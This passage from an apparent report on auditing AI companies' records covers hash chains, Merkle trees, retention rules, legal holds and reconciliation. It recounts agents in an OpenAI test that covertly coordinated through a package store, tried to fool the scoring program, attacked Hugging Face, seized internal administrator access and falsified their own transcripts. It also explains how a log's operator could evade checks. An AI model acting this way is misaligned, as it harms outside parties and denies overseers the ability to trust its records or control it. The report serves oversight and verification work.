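An AI company could follow the same rule by copying each message as it passes between the agent and the model, before any other software filters, summarises or stores it. A dashboard of last week's alerts is much too far removed from the original messages. The rule about declaring first also carries over easily, since a company that knew which runs the verifier had picked could correct its list of incidents for those runs alone.

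The rule about software patches does not carry over to AI companies. A sealed neutron detector may run the same software for years, but an AI company may change its logging code several times a week, and its engineers would soon resist if an outsider had to install each change. It would be more practical to record the fingerprint of every version as it goes live and keep the code, so that a verifier can later examine what was running on a given day. Verifiers would detect a bad change only months later and could not prevent it, but this is probably the most that a software company would accept.

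Data without these protections still have some use. The IAEA may compare an operator's unprotected readings with its own to see whether they are consistent, and a verifier can use a company's ordinary logs in the same way.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash, the fingerprint that the custody steps require, is the digital version of a metal seal. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns any file into a short number. SHA-256, one of the most common, always produces a 256-bit (32-byte) number, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

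A company can send a verifier the hash of a test report without revealing the results. If the company later replaces the report, the verifier can tell because the new file will have a different hash. But if the file contains only "pass" or "fail", the verifier can hash both words and see which one matches. The company should therefore add a random number to short entries before hashing them, and reveal the number when it reveals the contents.

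Reading records closely is a poor substitute for this kind of check. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) carefully altered 115 records of AI agents' runs, changing each in one place. The best of three AI models detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, judging each record by majority vote in groups of three, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

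A hash chain extends the protection of a hash from a single file to a growing log by linking each entry to the one before. The log in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, is a simple example. Each row contains a sequence number, the hash of the previous row, and its own hash, which the software calculates from the previous hash, the sequence number and the contents of the row. If someone edits row 500, its contents no longer match its hash. If they recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the copy in row 501, so they would have to recalculate every later row too. A checking program starts at the first row and reports the first mismatch.

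However, someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every row after the edit, which takes an ordinary computer only seconds for a million rows. The chain is then consistent but contains a false entry. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that this can be detected only if someone outside has a copy of the latest hash from before the rewrite. A company that shares none of its hash chain therefore protects the log against accidents and junior staff, but not against its administrators.

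How often the company should send out the latest hash depends on how fast someone could make a change, just as the interval between pictures from a surveillance camera at a nuclear site does. An hourly hash is enough to stop a manager from backdating an approval three months later, but it does little against software that can edit an entry within a second of writing it. Sending a hash every second would take less than three megabytes a day, so the amount of data is no reason to wait an hour.

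*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect a log on a machine that an attacker might later take over. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, then runs the key through a hash function to make the next one and destroys the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine at entry 501 finds only the current key. The hash function can't be reversed, so the attacker can't recover the earlier keys and can't alter the first 500 entries without detection. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can use it to check the log.

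The method works well against an intruder, but it doesn't protect entry 501 or any entry after it. It also assumes that the machine's owner wants it to work, and a company under audit could secretly save all the old keys. METR has warned that AI agents are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so the recorder and its keys must also be somewhere the agents can't reach.

### Proving one entry among a million

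A hash chain is inefficient for checking a single entry, because the verifier has to recalculate every link between that entry and the latest hash. In a log of a million entries, checking an early one can mean receiving a million hashes, or 32 megabytes.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Suppose a log has eight entries. The company hashes each one, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. It repeats this to get two, then one. This last hash, called the root, depends on every entry, so a change anywhere in the log changes the root.

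Now the verifier, who received the root in March, asks in June for proof that entry 3 was in the log. The company hands over entry 3 and three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one that covers entries 1 and 2, and the one that covers entries 5 to 8. The verifier then:

- hashes entry 3
- joins the result to the hash of entry 4 and hashes the pair, which gives the hash for entries 3 and 4
- joins that to the hash for entries 1 and 2, which gives the hash for entries 1 to 4
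- joins that to the hash for entries 5 to 8, which gives the root.

If the result matches the root from March, the log contained entry 3 in exactly this form in March. The company does not have to show any of the other seven entries to prove this.

The proof for a log with n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so doubling the log adds only one hash. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, the proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

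| Entries in the log | Hashes in a tree proof | Size of the tree proof | Hashes to send with a chain, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes | 32 kilobytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes | 32 megabytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes | 32 gigabytes |

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log of this kind for a setting very close to an AI audit. They assume that nobody trusts the log's operator and that auditors check the operator by demanding proofs. The operator must be able to prove that a particular entry is still in the log, and that the current log contains everything from an earlier version, in the same order, with new entries only at the end. The second proof is also short. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, cites 3 kilobytes of proof for Crosby and Wallach's log of 80 million events.

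Speed should not be an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 research prototype handled more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits a second. A company with a million agent runs a day and a hundred logged actions in each would write fewer entries, about 1,160 a second.

But the proofs only help if the verifier asks for them. A verifier who stores a year of roots and never requests an entry has no more evidence than one who received no roots, though the company will probably behave better if it expects a request.

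### Two logs for two audiences

The largest working example protects the web. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it relies on a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google's sites, and somebody used one to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Google had no way to know about that certificate until a user encountered it.

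Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built as Merkle trees. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue, and anyone can search the logs, so a bank can look for certificates in its name that it never requested. The logs now cover billions of certificates, according to *Right to History*. Major browsers also refuse most certificates without evidence of logging, which makes a secret certificate almost useless to an attacker. This may be the most useful part for AI companies to imitate. A company could similarly refuse network access to any agent run that lacks a receipt from the outside holder of the log.

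The dishonest operator of a log can still keep two trees, showing the bank one without the false certificate and the victim one with it. Each tree has a valid root and valid proofs, so neither the bank nor the victim notices anything. An AI company could do the same by giving its paid auditor one root and a state attorney general another.

The auditor and the attorney general can detect a company that keeps two logs by comparing the roots it gave them. If the company signs each root and the two hold different roots for the same hour, they have proof that it kept two logs, and it can't deny its own signatures. A software fault might be the cause, but the company would have to explain it. If the roots are from different hours, the company must prove that the later log only adds entries to the earlier one, which it can't do if any of the earlier entries differ.

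The simplest approach is to publish the root where everyone sees the same version. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who first proposed linking records with hashes to prove their dates, founded a company that printed a hash in the classified ads of The New York Times every week from 1995. To alter the company's records undetected, someone would have had to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

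Much of the recent work on logs for AI agents instead uses a blockchain, a public database that no single party controls. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes one but acknowledges that timestamping services and public logs may provide similar properties. More importantly, it notes that a log inside the operator's systems does not by itself remove the need to trust the operator. For a frontier company with a handful of verifiers, a signed email to all of them would do most of what a blockchain does, as long as they occasionally compare what they received.

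### What an intact log leaves unproven

A perfect set of proofs shows that nobody has changed the entries since the company sent out the root, but not that the entries were true when written or that they cover every event.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a widely available coding agent, then altered the agent's software so that it wrote false records while it worked. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the records were false from the start and had not changed since.

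Records can also be wrong without any dishonesty. The same researchers ran SWE-agent, another coding agent, without modifying it. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved record lacked actions that the model had requested and the software had refused. They noticed only because they kept a second record outside the agent's software. None of the 16 agent systems whose code they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

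The second record was far more effective than the hash chain. In the most rigorous test, where the researchers had set every rule beforehand, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks were few and small, and the researchers ran the second recorder themselves. At an AI company, a recorder outside the agent's software could still be inside the company. It would then protect the records against the agent and against faults, but not against the company's managers.

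The designers of these tools usually state their limits. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), one of the blockchain designs, lists completeness as an explicit "non-goal", meaning it does not try to ensure that every event reaches the recorder. The danger is that companies will overstate what the tools do. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" as a common claim and treats its two parts separately. Hashes, signatures and a checkpoint held by another party can reveal tampering, though no log is tamper-proof. Checking that a log is complete requires a record that the agent doesn't write.

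Timestamps have similar limits. Some systems, including *NovaFabric* (2026), which seals the whole record of an agent's session, have an outside service sign each hash with the time. This proves that a file existed by a certain date, which is useful for checking a claim such as "the company tested this version before 15 April". If a report has a timestamp from 12 April, an employee can't have written it in May.

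But an employee could have made up the results on 12 April. The company could also have logged two reports that day, one with good results and one with bad, and shown the verifier only the good one. Its proof would still be valid, because both reports are in the log. To prevent this, the log should have a readable index listing each document's type and the model it concerns, so the verifier can see that there are two reports and ask for both.

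### How long to keep the records

Most records are lost to scheduled automatic deletion. The retention rule that sets the schedule should depend on how long after an event someone might ask about it. If a company deletes its agent logs after 30 days, an auditor who comes in January to check the previous year can examine only December, or about 8% of the year. An annual audit needs at least a year of records plus the months the audit takes, so 18 months would be a sensible minimum. For the company with a million runs a day, storing 18 months of transcripts would cost about $4,400 a month at ordinary cloud prices.

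The law will require much less than this. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this duty begins on 2 December 2027 for some uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act requires these logs to be kept for at least six months. Many of a frontier company's internal agents may not count as high-risk, and Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

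The best argument for deleting early is privacy. Transcripts contain customers' data, and some customers have a legal right to have it erased. A company can delete the contents of an entry without breaking the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, each row's hash covers the system's decision and a fingerprint of the contents. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents, keeps the row, marks it as redacted and adds a new entry to record the erasure. A verifier can no longer read the details, but can still see, for example, that an agent asked for permission on 3 March, that the system refused, and when the software erased the details.

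A legal hold is an instruction to suspend the normal retention schedule and keep everything that may be relevant to a lawsuit or an investigation. In American courts, the duty to keep these records begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one.

A court has already imposed this duty on an AI company. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy promises. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. A broad hold is therefore technically possible, but it is unpopular and can cover the records of many people unconnected to the dispute.

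A hold can also fail because it depends on individual employees to preserve records. Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours by default, and during its litigation with the games company Epic, Google left employees to decide which chats to keep. In 2023 the judge found that Google had not done enough to preserve them. Many approvals related to AI commitments probably also happen in chat, so a verifier with a complete log of every agent run may still have no record of who decided to switch the monitor off.

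Breaking a voluntary commitment doesn't usually lead to a lawsuit, so the company may have no legal duty to preserve records. The verifier should write that duty, called a hold, into its agreement with the company. The hold should start automatically after events such as a serious alert, a security incident, a decision to pause or resume training, or a written request from the verifier. It should cover chats as well as logs, and only the verifier should be able to end it. The log should record when each hold starts and ends.

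A hold cannot recover files that were deleted before it began. OpenAI needed at least a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. If a company that took that long deleted its detailed logs after five days, the hold would begin too late to save the first records. Companies therefore have to routinely keep records for longer than the slowest plausible discovery would take, which could be months for a subtle problem.

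Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent sends an email that needed a person's approval, but the log that would show the approval was lost in a storage migration. The auditor can't report a violation, because the approval may have been given. Instead, the auditor should find the claim undecidable and report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

Judging a claim undecidable when records are missing is fair to an honest company, but it gives a dishonest one a reason to lose its worst records, since an undecidable claim looks better than a broken commitment. The commitment could remove most of that temptation by making the loss of any record under a hold a breach, whatever the record contained.

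## Testing whether the records handed over are complete

A rule against losing records does little unless the verifier can tell when a record is missing. The verifier can't tell this from the company's files alone, and needs a second set of records of the same events. Comparing the two sets to find what one of them lacks is called reconciliation.

### How drug inspectors find missing tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the laboratories where drug makers test their products. Inspectors can compare the results a laboratory reported with its instruments' audit trail, an automatic log of every test, change and deletion. If a test appears only in the audit trail, the laboratory may have left out a failure. If it appears only in the reports, staff may have invented it, or the audit trail may be faulty.

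Inspectors found both kinds of mismatch in October 2025 at Ava, a drug maker in Willowbrook, Illinois. According to FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026), a warning letter to the company, the audit trail of an infrared instrument showed no activity from 23 to 30 September, but the instrument's daily usage log and the test records listed drug tests on it that week. An analyst told the inspectors that the system often crashed. Either crashes or invented tests could explain the blank week, and the letter doesn't settle which.

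Other tests were missing from the reports. Analysts often ran what they called trial injections, putting a drug sample through an instrument before the official test. In one case, the trial results fell outside the permitted range, so the analyst ran the sample again from another position in the machine and reported only the second result, which was within the range. Nobody investigated the failures, and the laboratory notebook didn't show how the analyst had prepared those samples. One of the company's written procedures told staff to make a trial injection and leave it out of the raw data. An inspector who read only the reports would have seen a genuine test with a passing result.

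Ava blamed employees for breaking its procedures and a software update for letting users bypass access restrictions. The FDA wasn't satisfied and asked for an independent review of every trial injection from the past five years, and for interviews with current and former employees about inaccurate data. The inspectors were also a little lucky to find some deleted test sequences in a recycle bin, because the analysts had administrator rights and could have emptied it.

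An audit trail helps only if somebody reviews it, and Ava had no written procedure for doing so. RAPS (2016), a trade body, reported that another drug maker had adopted a procedure that January but hadn't done any reviews by the time inspectors came.

Inspectors can also use audit trails to check a company's attestations. In November 2015, a drug maker told inspectors that it had stopped making an ingredient in September. According to the FDA letter reproduced in Ofni Systems' *warning letter failure to maintain complete data*, audit trails showed that staff had tested batches of the ingredient on 5 and 6 November. The staff may have been testing old stock, but the inspectors now had specific batches to ask about.

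An AI company could run a safety test five times, call four of the runs "debugging" and publish only the fifth, much as Ava did with its samples. Some repeats are legitimate, because software fails and engineers have to start again. But the system that assigns computing power should have a record of all five runs, which a verifier can compare with the published results. The company and the verifier should agree beforehand that every run counts, including those that engineers abandoned.

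### Three visits to OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research carried out a reconciliation at OpenAI in summer 2026, after OpenAI traced the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators did and could not check. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

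OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, which became an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and most were trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

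OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The others resemble questions that METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind. None of the seven covers OpenAI's conduct. The investigators agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated the incident, so a verifier checking whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments would have needed different questions.

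The dates excluded even more. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, agents had started leaving each other notes in the package store in May. On 19 July, six days after the investigation's end date, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Even a complete set of records for the agreed dates would contain neither event. A verifier who can't choose the dates should at least ask what happened just before and after them, and report the answer.

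A press article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), gives an even shorter period, 7 to 13 July. In practice this is nearly right, because the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and virtually all the others dated from 7 July or later.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,196

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked for broader data. It also gave them the contents of the main message board, about 1.2 million entries, but only late on the last day. Most of the entries were fragments of files that agents had split to fit the board's limits.

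The investigators didn't learn until their second visit how OpenAI had chosen the roughly 285 transcripts. It had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the flaws that the agents had exploited. A keyword search is a natural way to begin an investigation, but it could have missed an agent that played a large part in the attack without using any of the keywords, for example by coordinating other agents or building a tool for them.

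To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agents that wrote only three of these. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six, or 40%, but with so few messages the true share could easily have been anywhere from 16% to 68%.

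OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. It sampled 2,000 messages, kept the roughly 300 that were very clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them to the transcripts that the investigators had. It estimated that these transcripts, from which the investigators had written two drafts of their report, held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators said in both drafts that the evidence was incomplete, but on the first visit they had no way to measure how much was missing.

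OpenAI deserves credit for producing a figure that made its own disclosure look poor, and for then providing much more data. Before the third visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed list of what they would need in order to check whether a larger set was complete, and it agreed to most of the list. OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the location of the main message board and found 1,196. Of these, 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. After adding the earlier set and removing duplicates, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts.

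The new search was better because it looked for every agent that had used the board, instead of only those that showed signs of wrongdoing. It therefore included agents that had only read messages or had refused to take part. Without them, nobody could estimate what share of the agents on the board joined the attack.

The larger set of transcripts also changed the findings. On their third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, a finding absent from the earlier drafts. The extra transcripts and a new search for tampering both contributed to this discovery.

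### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators repeated their test on the new set. They randomly selected 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July. For each message, an AI model searched all the transcripts for where an agent wrote it.

The model found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages. Another six came from agents in the set or from scripts those agents had written, but the model couldn't find the actions that produced them. In most of these cases, the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's computing environment had erased the relevant part. The author of the last message was missing from the set.

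Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that these agents' transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. Both are reasonable best guesses, but a sample of 100 messages can't quite support them at 95% confidence. If one message in the sample has a missing author, the true share could be as high as 4.7%. If seven of the 100 actions are missing from the transcripts, the transcripts could contain as little as 87% of the activity. A separate estimate suggests that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board, which is consistent with the sample.

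The test worked because OpenAI's systems stored the messages and the transcripts separately. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts of 200 active agents, many of the sampled messages would not have matched any transcript. The test could also have exposed careful editing, because the messages would still have been on the board even if someone had removed the passages in which agents wrote them from the transcripts.

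But the test has a serious limit, because it would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the message board. OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, and the investigators drew their sample from the same board, so such an agent would appear in neither. The result shows that the investigators had transcripts from nearly all the agents that posted on the board, but not that they had transcripts from nearly all the agents that misbehaved.

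The board may also not have held all the agents' messages, because agents communicated through other parts of the package store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages in the store. The investigators thought this was consistent with what they knew, but didn't check it carefully. OpenAI also reports that on 20 July it disabled 311 package-store repositories that agents had used to communicate, while the investigators' copy covered one location. The other repositories may have held very little, or agents may have created many of them after 13 July, but a count of the messages in each would have been better evidence than OpenAI's estimate.

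Agents might also have deleted messages, because they had administrator access to the package store before OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no successful attempts. They think deletions are unlikely to have made a material difference, but they can't rule it out.

### What OpenAI attested

The investigators separated what they had checked from what OpenAI had told them. The table adds a test that could have settled each point.

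| Statement | Basis for it | A test that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the set wrote nearly all the messages on the main board | The investigators' random sample | A larger sample |
| The transcripts were unredacted | OpenAI's attestation; the investigators noticed no sign of redaction | Comparison with fingerprints sent to an outsider before the investigation |
| A change of package store on 6 July erased the earlier messages | OpenAI's attestation | Inspection of the old store |
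| No critical step between 26 June and 6 July was missing | OpenAI's attestation; the investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July | A random sample of transcripts from those days |
| OpenAI's own researchers could not use the main model after the incident | OpenAI's statement | The model's access log |

OpenAI's statement about the messages before 6 July needs to be checked against its own technical report. Agents had gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June and were already leaving each other messages there. OpenAI told the investigators that switching to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July wiped the earlier messages. But the report says that OpenAI took the compromised store offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage".

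The two statements could both be true if the new store started empty while the old one remained on a disk. If that disk still has the messages, a verifier could use them to check whether anything important happened in the ten days for which the investigators had only OpenAI's word. A verifier who is told that a record no longer exists should always ask about backups, disks that engineers set aside and copies made for other teams.

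The attestation that the transcripts were unredacted is easier to believe. The tracing test partly supports it, because heavy redaction would probably have removed more of the actions that wrote messages. But the test would not have revealed cuts to an agent's reasoning or to actions that left nothing on the board.

### Gaps inside the transcripts

Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some ended too early. They also had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't feasibly reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, such as in a website's reply.

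They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, the test favoured stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to establish the order of events over several days, but could be useless for checking a promise to review every serious alert within four hours.

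The investigators also couldn't run the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't test whether the model would act the same way in a similar situation. Their account of why the agents acted as they did is therefore based on what the agents wrote at the time.

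Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which was wrong. It overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also described an agent's dishonest code submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious.

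GPT-5.6 Sol did the searching for the completeness test. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have, and they suspect that it was too charitable to the agents whose transcripts it read. If it had claimed to find messages that weren't there, the set would have looked more complete than it was. A verifier can guard against this fairly easily by having a person check each of the 93 claimed matches, since the text of a message should match the action that wrote it. For the rest of the analysis, a model from a different developer would be better, although a company may refuse to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

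The most worrying gap is that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, so the recorded actions or results differed from the real ones. The agents wrongly thought an automated scorer would read the transcripts and mark the agents down for cheating. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents often discussed them openly in their written reasoning. But the search missed some cases that the investigators found by other means, and more skilful falsifications would have been harder to notice.

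A transcript can look complete, with an entry for every step, and still not record what the agent did. Verifiers can't detect this by counting entries, but they might by comparing the transcript with a second record that the agent can't access.

### How much could still be missing

A verifier can use the same arithmetic that sets an inspector's sample size to estimate the most that could be missing. Suppose the verifier picks 100 random items from one record, looks for each of them in the files the company handed over and finds all 100. If 3% of the items were missing from the files, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. The verifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 3% is missing.

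As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the sample size. The size of the full record hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The verifier has to draw the sample from the other record. If the verifier picks 100 files from the company's folder, all 100 will be in the folder even if other files are missing from it. An auditor in a hurry could make much the same mistake by choosing runs from an index that the company built from that folder.

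A small percentage of missing records can also hide a serious event. If a company ran 30,000 agents in a week and the records for 3% were missing, that would be 900 agents, more than the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face. The gap would hardly matter if those agents were typical of the rest, but records often disappear for a reason, such as a crash that an agent caused or a test environment that nobody monitored, and the missing agents may have behaved much worse. The verifier should therefore investigate the cause of every missing item in the sample, even when there are few.

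### Estimating a total from two incomplete logs

Sometimes neither record is a full list. For example, a company may have one log of incidents that its monitoring software detected and another of incidents that staff reported. If the two logs are independent, a verifier can use the overlap between them to estimate how many incidents are in neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging some and counting how many of the next catch have tags.

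Suppose the monitor's log contains 900 incidents, the staff log contains 400, and 360 appear in both. The monitor detected 360 of the 400 incidents that staff reported, or 90%. If it also detected 90% of all incidents, then 900 is 90% of the total, so the total is 1,000. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which here gives 900 × 400 ÷ 360 = 1,000.

| | Staff reported it | Staff did not report it |
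|---|---|---|
| Monitor detected it | 360 | 540 |
| Monitor missed it | 40 | about 60 (estimated) |

The two logs together contain 940 different incidents, so the estimate implies that about 60 are in neither. If the company gives the verifier a list of 700 incidents and calls it complete, the verifier can identify at least 240 that are missing from the list and has reason to suspect that about 60 more are missing.

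The verifier also needs a reliable way to tell when two entries describe the same incident. If staff and the monitor use different names for an incident, the verifier might recognise only 300 of the 360 pairs. The estimate would rise to 1,200, which would make it look as if the company had missed far more incidents than it had. Shared run numbers and accurate times would prevent most of these mistakes.

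### Events that escape both records

The estimate of 1,000 depends on the two logs being independent, meaning that incidents recorded in one log are no more or less likely than the rest to appear in the second. Suppose another 500 incidents occurred in a test environment where the monitor was off and no staff were watching. Neither log would include them. The counts would still be 900, 400 and 360, so the formula would give 1,000, although the true total was 1,500.

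Chance alone would move the estimate by only about 25 either way, so a report could truthfully give a range of 975 to 1,025 and still be wrong by 500. Larger logs would narrow the range without correcting the error.

A less extreme version of this problem is probably common. A spectacular incident is likely to trigger the monitor and prompt people to talk, while a subtle one may do neither. The overlap then consists mostly of spectacular incidents, which makes the monitor look better than it is and the estimate too low. If the logs cover different parts of the company, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

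The sample of 100 items fails for the same reason. It can show how many of the events in one record are missing from another, but it can't include an event that is missing from both. If both records depend on the same switch, server or careless team, finding no discrepancies is almost no evidence that the records are complete. The investigators at OpenAI partly avoided this problem by comparing systems that stored their data separately, but both systems could still miss an agent that stayed off the message board.

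Drug inspectors have run into this limit too. In two cases, they could see that records were missing but had nothing from which to reconstruct them. Ofni Systems' *warning letter no audit trail function was enabled* reproduces an FDA letter about a laboratory where analysts could delete tests from a "Test" folder. Nobody had switched on the audit trail for that folder, so the company couldn't establish which tests its staff had run, who had run them or when the files had disappeared. Clinical Pathways' *FDA Warning Letter to Sponsor* (2025) describes a clinical trial in which somebody had deleted critical data and the audit trails.

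To find the kinds of incidents that both logs miss, a verifier could get the agreement of a few senior people to set off 50 harmless test incidents across the company's systems, including the obscure ones, and then check which ones appear in each log. If the same eight are missing from both, the verifier shouldn't rely on the two-log estimate for the systems where those eight occurred.

The second record should also come from a system that fails for different reasons and, ideally, belongs to someone else. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions in its own reconstruction of the July attack, according to its account in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The reconstruction covers 9 to 13 July. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peak on 11 July with 7,677 actions, and messages on the agents'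 board peaked on the same day. OpenAI also reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files. These matches make it very likely that the two companies were describing the same attack, but they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's transcripts were complete.

A verifier could test whether the transcripts are complete by picking 100 actions at random from Hugging Face's list and looking for each one in the transcripts. This would catch agents that had attacked Hugging Face without using the message board, which the investigators' own test could not do. The test would still be imperfect because Hugging Face listed only the actions it could recover, and reconstructed them partly from logs that the agents had left on a hijacked machine. It also works only when agents attack somebody outside the company. If they misbehave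 entirely inside it, an outside firm may have no record except the amount of computing power they used.

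## Evidence from staff, affected parties and suppliers

Staff, affected parties and suppliers can provide evidence that never passes through the AI company's files, so the company can't lose or trim it there. An engineer who switched off a monitoring system for a weekend will probably remember doing it, even if the log of that weekend is gone. A business that an AI agent broke into has its own server logs, and a cloud provider knows how many chips the company rented. The verifier still has to test this evidence as rigorously as anything the company provides.

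### Choosing whom to interview

The verifier should choose the interviewees, because a company that chooses them will tend to offer managers who can explain the policy well but weren't present when staff had to apply it. The verifier can find names in the on-call rota, the log of who reviewed which alerts, the list of people who can read the model weights, and the list of people who left during the period.

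Suppose 200 people work on a company's AI agents, and 20 of them know that the monitor was off for a week in spring. If the verifier picks ten of the 200 at random, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the ten knows. If only half of the 20 would admit it, the verifier's chance of hearing about the gap in monitoring falls to 41%. If the company chooses whom to interview and leaves out those 20, the chance is zero, even though the interviews will seem just as convincing.

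Some interviewees should come from outside the random sample, such as whoever was on call that week. Former employees have less to fear from managers, but some have a grudge or own shares in the company, which could bias their accounts. Interviewing more people than necessary helps protect sources' identities. If the verifier speaks to only two engineers and then reports that the monitor was off, colleagues can easily guess who disclosed it.

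In November 2002 the Security Council gave United Nations weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, reported in January 2003 that they had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad, and that all of them would speak only at the Iraqi monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present. American officials treated such refusals as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but nobody found any stockpiles after the invasion. The scientists had good reason to fear their government whether or not it had weapons. If a company insists on having its lawyer in the room, the verifier should therefore report that the interviews are weak evidence, not that the company has something to hide. A fair compromise is to let interviewees bring their own lawyer.

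Verifiers should ask staff about specific events. "Tell me about the last serious alert you handled" produces details that the verifier can compare with the log, while "Do you review serious alerts within four hours?" encourages people to just say yes. People remember reasons fairly well but times badly, so the log is better evidence of when something happened, and the interview is better evidence of why. Verifiers should also ask how each person knows what they describe, since two engineers who give the same account may both have read it in the same internal memo.

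### What protects people who speak

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI companies. A company may not punish them for reporting certain dangers or use a contract to stop them. The protection has three important limits:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who notices an odd bill for computing power is not one of them.
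- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act reserves that term for risks such as one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The employee must report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

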